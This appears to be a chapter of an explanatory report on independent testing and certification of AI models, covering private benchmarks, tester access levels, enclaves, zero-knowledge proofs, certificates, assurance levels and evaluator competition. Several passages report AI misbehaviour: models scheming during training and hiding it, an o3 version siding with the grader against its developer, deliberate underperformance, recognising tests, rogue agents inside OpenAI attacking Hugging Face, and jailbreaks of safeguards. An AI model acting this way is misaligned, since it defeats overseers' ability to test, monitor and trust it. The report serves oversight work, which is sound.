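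A sensible compromise is to publish one set of questions and keep another secret. Outsiders can then check the quality of the public set, and a model that does much better on it than on the private set is suspect. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) uses this approach. Its two sets produced almost the same ratings for 47 models and settings, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public set.

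The hospital group could build a private test from its old patient messages, which have probably never been on the web. Its staff already know which ones turned out to be urgent. It would have to remove patients' personal details before sending the messages to any developer's servers.

### A simulated market with private tests

Dave and colleagues simulated what might happen if a whole market moved to private benchmarks. Their simulation covers 40 months and has six developers, an evaluator, 51 groups of customers, a news outlet, a regulator and four kinds of funder. The developers' models differ in six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as agents. The developers, regulator and funders are controlled by language models in one version and follow fixed rules in the other.

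Developers in the simulation learn which abilities raise their scores and invest in those. Customers choose partly by score, but their satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between its published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it most closely matched.

Making all 13 benchmarks private shrank this gap on ten and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. With fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine and widened on four.

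The gap can widen because a private test in this simulation also weights abilities slightly differently from the public one. Clinical Reasoning mainly tests knowledge, but its private version gives more weight to reasoning, which developers have worked harder to improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. If knowledge counts for 65% of the public test and reasoning for 35%, the model scores 0.605. If the private weights are 45% and 55%, it scores 0.665, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

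The result depends heavily on choices made by Dave and colleagues, who set the weights themselves and didn't check whether any real private benchmark differs from its public version in this way. When the private tests had the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they measured the gap only for customers who cared most about safety, it reversed on four of the 13 benchmarks. The researchers use the simulation only to generate hypotheses. Testers could check this one by comparing what the public and private questions of a real benchmark reward.

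An appendix examines evaluator capture, in which an evaluator becomes dependent on the companies it tests. In this scenario, the evaluator charges developers for each submission, lets them keep their best score, and gives paying developers early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the average gap between scores and satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. One developer's market share rose by about eight percentage points on average, while the share of its budget spent on safety fell by about two.

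The wider gap is to be expected from selecting the best of many submissions, but the paper's formula for the effect, √(2 ln N), overstates it. For 20 submissions, the formula gives 2.45 standard deviations, while the correct value is about 1.87. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but are too few to estimate its size. For competition between developers, even the direction is uncertain, because the market became less concentrated in both of these runs but tended to become more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules.

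## How can a model be tested without exposing the developer's or the tester's secrets?

Running the hospital group's private test on Heron's servers would let the developer read the questions. The developer could instead hand over Heron's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, but developers almost never agree to this because anyone who copied the file would have the product. In August 2026, researchers reported on a trial with a Google model that protected both sides' secrets. They knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public, which sees neither the weights nor the questions, wants proof that a published score came from the model listed beside it.

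### What each level of access lets a tester find

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Each includes everything in the level above it in the table:

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, a switch for the safety filters, a list of safeguards | Find obvious dangers, and tell a refusal from an inability |
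| AL2, grey box | The probability of each word, further training on the tester's own data, details of the developer's tests | Estimate rare behaviour, draw out hidden abilities, attack safeguards more precisely |
| AL3, white box | The model's internal activity, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | Look for behaviour that questions miss, including deliberate underperformance, and check the developer's claims |

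A tester who uses Heron's public API, the connection that customers' software uses, gets less access than AL1 because the safety filters stay on and request limits may leave too few answers for a reliable score.

Token probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. Suppose Heron would give a particular dangerous answer once in 100 attempts. A tester who sees only answers may need hundreds of attempts to estimate that rate. If the answer is three tokens long and Heron gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a tester at AL2 can multiply these to get 1%. Each other wording of the answer would need a separate calculation.

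In open-weight models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questions missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model.

They designed the levels to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read AL1 as matching what the code calls best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as more innovative methods. They think developers could offer AL2 now. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

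Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine training as well. It argues that a model might begin to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, partway through training and then learn to hide this before anyone tests the finished version. Evaluators would first see partly trained versions, then the training data, and finally records of what staff did about warning signs. In one Apollo experiment, an early version of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time.

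Evaluators seldom get this much access. MINT Research notes that the researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had agreed to a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training.

### The security risks of access

Deeper access also gives a thief, or a careless evaluator, more to work with. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google. Their matrix rates each combination of access and threat as low, medium or high. These are the threats with a high rating:

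| What the evaluator can reach | High-rated threats | Some suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Jailbreaks, or ways around the safety training | Time limits, agreed rules for disclosing findings |
| Internals, read only | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, a workspace that blocks exports |
| Internals, with power to change them | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Isolated systems for further training, credentials that expire |
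| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities, accidental exposure | Approval on a need-to-know basis |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training, secure storage |
| Connected tools | Access that outlasts the test | Checklists for ending access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual use |

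The ratings draw on three workshops, and the whole project involved 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous category. This is a problem for evaluators because one of the main benefits of AL2, further training on their own data, falls into that category. The list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering.

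Hurel and colleagues also make developers responsible for every technical safeguard. The theft of METR's access key suggests that evaluators need safeguards of their own, such as an automatic alarm for unusual use.

### Escrow and hashed answers

Instead of guarding a secret after sharing it, the two sides can try to avoid sharing it. The main proposals differ in who sees what:

| Method | Who else sees the weights | Who else sees the questions | Whom people must still trust |
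|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The escrow body | The escrow body | The escrow body |
| Hashed answers | Nobody | Everyone, though the answers stay secret | The tester, and whoever reports the model's answers |
| Secure enclave | Nobody | Nobody | The chipmaker, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The developer | The authors of the proof software |

An escrow body would receive the model from the developer and the questions from the tester, run the test on its own computers, report the score and delete both. Kaggle does something similar, with less security, in competitions where entrants submit a model and get back a score on hidden data. The test needs no extra computing, but outsiders have only the escrow body's word that it used the right model. The body would also be an attractive target for thieves. Moving a huge model off the developer's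 custom systems is difficult, so an inspector might instead supervise the test in the developer's data centre. No one has reported piloting escrow with a frontier model.

*Hashmarks* (2023) describes a way to test models that keeps only the answers secret. A hash function turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the text. The tester publishes the questions with hashed answers, and anyone can mark a model by hashing its answer and comparing the codes. This takes almost no computation and works for a model of any size. It suits questions about pathogens, for example, where a published answer key could be dangerous.

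A match shows that somebody supplied the tester's answer, but not that the answer is right or that Heron produced it. Short answers can also be guessed. If the answer must be one of 100,000 chemical names, and a deliberately slow hash function takes a second per guess, one computer can try them all in about 28 hours. A correct answer in different words fails, because the codes must match exactly. *Hashmarks* says that the balance between checking for dangerous knowledge and spreading it is imperfect.

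### A sealed test in a secure enclave

An enclave is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside. It also provides attestation: the hardware signs a description of the software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature with the vendor's public key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a testing protocol from these two features. With Heron and the hospital group's messages, it would work like this:

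1. The enclave starts a basic program that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key and a secret key that never leaves the enclave.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the program. The developer and the hospital group check this before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts Heron's weights so that only the enclave can open them. The hospital group does the same with its messages, the correct labels and the grading program.
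4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes a hash of each side's files, and runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest.
5. Only the overall result comes out, for example that Heron caught 46 of 50 urgent messages. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the weights, the messages and the grading program.
6. The signed statement goes into a public log.

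The hospital group's insurer could then confirm that the result came from those exact files without seeing any of them.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, so the signed result would probably have understated the real product's performance.

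Newer GPUs have a built-in enclave mode that removes most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with the mode on and off. In well-configured systems, the mode slowed models, including one with 229 billion parameters, by about 1–3%, but poorly configured systems lost 30–40% of their performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays about 21–30% longer on an older chip. Even a 40% loss is tolerable for a test that runs once.

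Model size is a harder limit. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid list has 397 billion parameters. Their machine's eight GPUs had about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, but the most powerful models can need several. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a researchers' meeting in May, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for models that large.

Schnabl and colleagues argue that encrypted memory also stops attackers with physical access to the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disagrees, stating that enclaves defend against hostile software but are not secure by design against physical attack. Protection against physical attack matters most when the machine is in the developer's own data centre.

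### The Gemini trial

In August 2026, Google let outsiders test a commercial model in an enclave. The evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only public material and GPT-2, a small, old model.

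Each side had to bring code that it didn't want the other to read, so encryption alone would not have been enough. Google's hidden code could have copied the prompts out of the enclave. The designers therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided that those parts used only approved functions that could not access the network. Converting all of Gemini's code to meet this condition proved too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of it would remain uninspected. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the trial gives limited assurance to anyone who distrusts Google.

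The trial's technical report cites NVIDIA measurements of less than 5% computing overhead. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses to its prompts, then gave Google a confidential report. The trial therefore protected the developer and the tester, but nobody published a score, so the public had no result to check.

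### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. When Heron answers a question, the developer's computers also produce a mathematical proof that those weights generated that answer from that question. VAIL, a project that promotes such proofs for evaluations, explains that changing the model, inputs, outputs or testing program would break the proof.

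The developer still sees the questions, because it needs them to run the model. A tester who wants to hide them as well needs an enclave or new questions for each test.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and can be checked in about 17 seconds without a GPU. Producing proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

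This overhead would be too great for a chatbot with millions of users, but it hardly matters for a test. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove 500 requests of 1,000 tokens in about 76 minutes.

The proof's limited coverage is a bigger problem. A limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most agent tasks. FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its top-scoring token, while commercial services normally use decimals and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Unless the developer served the whole-number version to customers, the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one they use. Users must also trust the software, since Anthropic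 doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the random choices, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens and models of up to about 32 billion parameters. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the method suits open-weight models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the weights hidden and can prove replies from ordinary services that use random sampling, which addresses FlashProve's main shortcoming.

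Proofs that require less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a small part for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older full proof took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. A spot check can miss a change elsewhere, though repeated checks would make cheating riskier.

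### A valid proof of a bad test

At most, these methods prove that a result came from running a particular test on a particular model. They don't prove that the test is sound. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench, and an enclave would have given that score a valid signature. A model can also recognise a test as easily inside an enclave as outside one.

Customers may also get a different configuration from the one the evaluator tested. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests, but the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A proof about the weights would not have been enough to verify it, because a developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its weights.

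Schnabl and colleagues offer a way to check the weights after release. The enclave that serves customers compares Heron's hash with the one in the public log, and stops if they differ. This would cover every customer only if the developer ran its whole service in enclaves. The hospital group could instead demand zero-knowledge proofs for a few live replies that it picked at random. Either method could confirm that Heron's weights were the ones tested, but the instructions, filters and tools around Heron would need separate checks.

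## What can a safety or capability certificate say?

Even if the hospital group could prove it was using the same Heron an evaluator had tested, it would still need to know what the evaluator had concluded. It would learn almost nothing from the words "certified safe". A useful certificate contains a claim narrow enough for a test to disprove, with enough detail for readers to see whether it covers their use.

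### The parts of a certificate

Kalkar and colleagues list what a verification record should specify. The list includes the system's version and everything connected to it, the permitted and excluded uses, the people who use it, who makes the final decision, and whatever the evaluator left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that an audit report should give its level of assurance and its reasoning, and explain any exclusions. A certificate for Heron, with invented figures, might look like this:

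| Part | Heron's certificate |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron rarely marks an urgent message as routine |
| System and version | Heron 2.1 with the hospital group's own instructions, connected to the message inbox but not to patient records |
| Conditions of use | Messages in English from adults; a nurse reads messages marked urgent at once and all others within a day |
| Threshold | Heron misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages and marks no more than 20% of routine ones as urgent |
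| Evidence | On last year's messages, Heron missed 1 of 600 urgent ones and marked 300 of 2,000 routine ones as urgent |
| Confidence | At 95% confidence, Heron misses less than about 0.8% of urgent messages and wrongly flags less than about 16.4% of routine ones |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the group changes its instructions |
| Not tested | Children, other languages, photographs, messages written to manipulate Heron, theft of the model |

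Without the threshold's second number, a version of Heron that marks everything as urgent could pass. The conditions matter just as much. If a nurse reads every message within a day, a mistake by Heron usually delays a patient's care by some hours. A hospital that dropped the nurse would be running a different and more dangerous system, which the certificate would not cover.

Statistics can show whether Heron meets the 1% threshold but not whether 1% is acceptable. If the group receives a million messages a year and 2% are urgent, a 1% miss rate means 200 delayed patients a year. Someone has to decide whether that is better than what tired staff manage now. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks need regulation and evaluators apply the criteria they are given.

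### Why safety is harder to certify than a capability

As with elicitation, one success can prove that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt does little to show that the model lacks it. Most safety claims are therefore hard to prove, because proving them means showing that some failure is absent or rare. Reliability claims are hard to prove for the same reason, even when they are about usefulness rather than safety. One correct booking proves that an agent can book a flight, but a company needs many trials to check that it gets 99% of bookings right. A careful evaluator certifies a failure rate rather than claiming that an agent never fails, since a single failure would disprove that claim.

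Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If customers then use the model 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000.

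The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run of 3,000 would happen at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the model is safe.

Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials. An evaluator needs 300 trials without a failure for a limit of 1%, 30,000 for 0.01%, and three million for one in a million. A failure during the test raises the limit. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so Heron's one miss in 600 trials gives a limit of 0.8%.

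The trials must also test the claim being certified. If the hospital group tested Heron on 3,000 messages picked at random, only about 60 would be urgent, and catching all 60 would show only that Heron misses fewer than 5% of urgent messages. To get 600 urgent ones, the group would have to search through about 30,000 old messages. Rewordings of the same message would not count as independent trials.

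Finally, the rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Last year's messages won't include the symptoms of a new virus, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Attackers break the assumption because they search for inputs that fail. A safeguard may hold against 3,000 random requests and then fail almost every time once somebody posts a working trick online. A certificate for protection against misuse should therefore state how hard skilled people tried to get past the safeguard, for example that ten experts spent 100 hours each and failed. This is a weaker claim than a failure rate, but it describes what the test established.

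### "Insufficient evidence" as a result

A certificate scheme needs at least three possible verdicts. These invented results all concern Heron's 1% threshold for missed urgent messages:

| Missed messages | Observed rate | 95% lower and upper limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 | 0.17% | 0.01% and 0.8% | Meets the threshold |
| 15 of 600 | 2.5% | 1.5% and 3.8% | Fails |
| 4 of 600 | 0.67% | 0.2% and 1.5% | Insufficient evidence |
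| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% and 3.0% | Insufficient evidence |

The last row is the easiest to misread because a developer could truthfully advertise that Heron made no mistakes, even though the test was too small to support the claim. More trials might settle the last two cases either way.

Evidence can be insufficient for reasons other than sample size. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. According to METR's updated review, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. METR also cited its earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. Neither criticism meant that the risk was high, but both gave Anthropic specific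 problems to fix, and METR wrote the updated review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Evaluators also need a verdict for developers that refuse them the access they request. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cite the rules of financial auditing as a precedent. Those rules distinguish between an adverse opinion, which requires evidence that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer of opinion, which an auditor gives when there is too little evidence to judge. AI evaluators should keep the same distinction. A refusal is a good reason to withhold a certificate and to tell the public why, but buyers should respond differently to a system that evaluators could not inspect than to one they found unsafe.

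### Assurance levels

Two auditors may reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports:

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors still assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers, written reasoning and token probabilities from several versions; safety filters that auditors can switch off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | That most of what the company tells them is true | $300,000–$600,000 |
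| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, training logs, records of decisions; staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
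| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. At AAL-2, auditors can also catch sloppiness and selective reporting, because they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they could still miss fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the company or its government has a strong reason to cheat, such as the agreement between the United States and China on AI safety that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

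These levels differ from the similarly named access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month. For example, AAL-1 includes token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues place in AL2. A certificate that cites a level needs to identify the scale.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would benefit if such audits were widely adopted.

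An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a low level doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the system.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, grades the system instead of the audit. Its first full version, from December 2024, sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Automatic graders decide which replies break MLCommons' rules. The grade then mostly depends on how the share of bad replies compares with that of a reference, which MLCommons derived from small models that anyone can download. The last column supposes that the reference gives bad replies to 2% of prompts:

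| Grade | Rule | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% bad replies | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | Below 1% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference's rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | Up to three times the reference's rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | Above 6% |

Buyers can interpret a comparison with a reference more easily than a percentage. Few know whether 2% is a lot, but most can understand that a system did about as well as other available models. However, a grade of "Good" doesn't show whether the reference itself is safe enough. A model could also lose a grade without changing if MLCommons switched to a safer reference, so a certificate that quotes an AILuminate grade should name the benchmark version.

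Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and a limit this low is hard to measure. Eleven bad replies on a 12,000-prompt test would be just under 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence. Grading errors could matter more. If the automatic graders wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, a perfect chatbot would score a 0.5% failure rate and miss the top grade.

A certificate could include both a grade and an assurance level, because they measure different things. An AILuminate grade is based only on a model's replies, not on an evaluation of the company behind it. Even an Excellent grade would provide limited assurance at most.

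### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

A real verdict on a frontier developer's safety claims looks less tidy than Heron's. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July, including one used only internally. It rates the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, as low. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", as the blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

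Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Its main argument, simplified, is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they could use covertly, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is unlikely, and that if such misalignment did exist, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less sure of the last point for a model that is misaligned in every situation.

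In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

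METR's verdict is like the last row of Heron's table, where the best guess after no failures in 100 trials may be that failures are rare, although the test can't exclude a rate of 3%. METR gave its best guess and then said how little the evidence could exclude. A press release containing only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out most of what a reader needs.

The reasons for agreement matter too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1%. If two of the layers each have a 50% chance of failing instead, the chance that all three fail rises to 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. Jurkovic and colleagues don't assign such probabilities, but their reasoning relies mostly on one layer, the one that weakens as models improve. Their agreement therefore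 gives little reassurance about a much more capable successor.

The evidence behind the verdict was thin by the standards of the assurance levels. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They saw more confidential argument than an AAL-1 auditor might, but did none of the testing that AAL-1 involves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They had started work before Anthropic gave a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that change five days before the review came out.

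METR had much more access when it assessed another part of the same report, on AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A certificate that reported only the level of risk would have left out that the threshold may have been crossed.

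Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Developers may have good reasons for such changes, but "below the threshold" means little unless a certificate states the threshold in full, with its date.

### When an update voids a certificate

Kalkar and colleagues would limit a finding to one version, so they would require a new assessment after every update, including changes to other parts of the system. This is the safest rule, but it could be expensive. If Heron's developer updated the model every month and paid for an AAL-1 audit each time, it would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. It might also delay security fixes to avoid another audit.

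Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which each certificate lists the assumptions it depends on and is valid only while they all remain true. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review a training run or a release when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously. The difficulty is agreeing on which changes are important enough to require a new assessment, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no consensus on this exists for AI.

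New weights, different instructions or a connection to patient records should suspend Heron's certificate, but a new inbox colour should not. For less clear-cut changes, the evaluator could rerun its 600 urgent messages overnight and order a full assessment only if the results changed. It would have to replace the messages from time to time, as with any private test.

A developer can also try to make a verdict last longer by defining which future models it will cover. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment also applied to later models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The approach is sensible if the scope depends on something measurable, such as scores on particular tests, but risky if those tests are poor at detecting the change that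 matters. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research had a narrower scope. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR points out that neither the argument nor METR's own review applies to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

The hardest changes to handle are those nobody notices. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. A certificate that depended on that classifier would have looked valid throughout. An expiry date limits the damage from such a fault, but detecting it early requires monitoring.

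### Certifying a company

A certificate for one model may be correct and still give a false impression of its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that is safe in a single conversation may become dangerous as part of an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Or the public service may be well protected while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

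They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Records of computer use can reveal a training run the auditors didn't know about. Interviews can show whether staff follow the release procedure when a launch is late.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their case because it came from agents working inside OpenAI, so a certificate for the chatbot that OpenAI sold to customers would have had no bearing on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study of agents inside four companies, is an early attempt at an assessment relevant to such attacks. Testing the models alone could not have shown whether those agents could hide a rogue operation, because that also depends on the company's monitoring.

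Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, would never attach a finding to a developer, a family of models or a brand. Otherwise a company could use a favourable audit of its head office to sell products that nobody had tested. A finding about one hospital should not automatically apply to another with different patients.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they are written for different readers. A government worried about stolen weights or rogue agents needs information about the company, which a certificate for sorting messages can't provide. The hospital group needs to know how many urgent messages Heron misses in its own inbox, and even a flawless audit of Heron's developer wouldn't measure that. The audit could still affect how the group uses its certificate. If auditors found that the developer often changed its models without telling customers, the group would have good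 reason to repeat its 600-message test every week instead of waiting for an announcement.

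## Does competition among evaluators make their verdicts lenient?

Heron's developer would probably choose the evaluator for its certificate, so rival evaluators would compete for its business. They could offer better tests or lower prices, but they could also offer tests that are easier to pass. Which of these wins the contract depends largely on who picks the evaluator and whether anyone else learns of a failed test.

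### The case for competition

When there is only one evaluator, its blind spots affect every buyer. With several, one may find a danger that another missed, or show that a rival's test is faulty. If competition lowered prices, small developers could afford a certificate. An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, because developers won't pay much for a certificate that buyers have stopped believing.

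*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives a formal argument for competition. In its model, a certifier learns a seller's quality and decides how much of it to reveal to buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

As a simplified example, suppose models are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and a single certifier confirms only that a model isn't worthless. Buyers will pay about $50 for a certified model, since that is the average value, and nothing for an uncertified one, since they assume it is worthless. Nearly every developer will then pay up to $50 for the certificate. A rival certifier could win over the developers of the best models by publishing finer grades. Lizzeri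 shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know.

The certifiers in this model follow the disclosure rule they commit to. They may reveal very little, but they never call a bad product good.

### Issuer-pays and ratings shopping

Under the issuer-pays model, the company that wants a favourable verdict chooses and pays its assessor. The name comes from credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays for the bond's rating. This allows ratings shopping, in which the company seeks several assessments and uses only the best.

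A developer can gain by shopping among evaluators even when all of them are honest. Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail the model is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a developer that can hide failures has about a 49% chance of getting a pass to show its customers. With five evaluators, the chance is about 67%.

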